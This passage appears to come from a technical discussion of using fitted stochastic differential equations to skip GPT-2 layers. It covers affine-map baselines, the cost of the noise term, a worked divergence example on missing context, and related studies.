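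When an equation is used to skip layers, one baseline is to simply delete those layers, which can be a strong baseline in the middle of a network. Another is a single affine map fitted from the activations at the start of the jump to those at its end. This second baseline is particularly relevant to equations with a linear drift, such as the one fitted to GPT-2, because several linear steps multiply out to one matrix. Modeling the intermediate layers then adds nothing to the final prediction that a directly fitted map couldn't provide. In GPT-2 Medium, such a map needs about one million multiplications per token, while the matrices of a single layer need about 12.6 million.

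The noise term makes such a surrogate worse at predicting a particular hidden state. If the drift alone predicts the real state with a mean squared error of s², adding independent noise of variance s² raises the error to 2s². The noise could help only if one simulated many paths and averaged their next-token probabilities, which would use up much of the computation the surrogate saves.

Averaging predictions over many simulated paths can't restore missing context. Suppose that after "bank" the real model gives "account" 90 percent and "water" 10 percent in texts about money, and the reverse in texts about rivers. If the equation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of text, each simulated path produces one of these two predictions at random, with equal probability. The average divergence from the real model is then 0.88 nats. Averaging over many paths gives both words 50 percent and reduces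 the divergence to 0.37 nats. The remaining divergence is due to the context that the equation lacks.

This is a serious obstacle for any equation that follows each token separately. Such an equation could work only if the replaced layers move little important information between tokens, or if its drift also depended on the other tokens' activations. That drift would need something like attention, which would reduce the saving further.

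No study appears to have tested a fitted SDE in this way. Sarfati and colleagues measured next-token probabilities after restricting GPT-2 to 256 directions per layer, but the real layers still did the computation. Yoo replaced hidden states with predicted ones and measured the effect on the output, but used maps without noise and predicted only one layer ahead. Latent Flow Transformer comes closest, but its flow is deterministic and wasn't fitted to describe the path through the layers.
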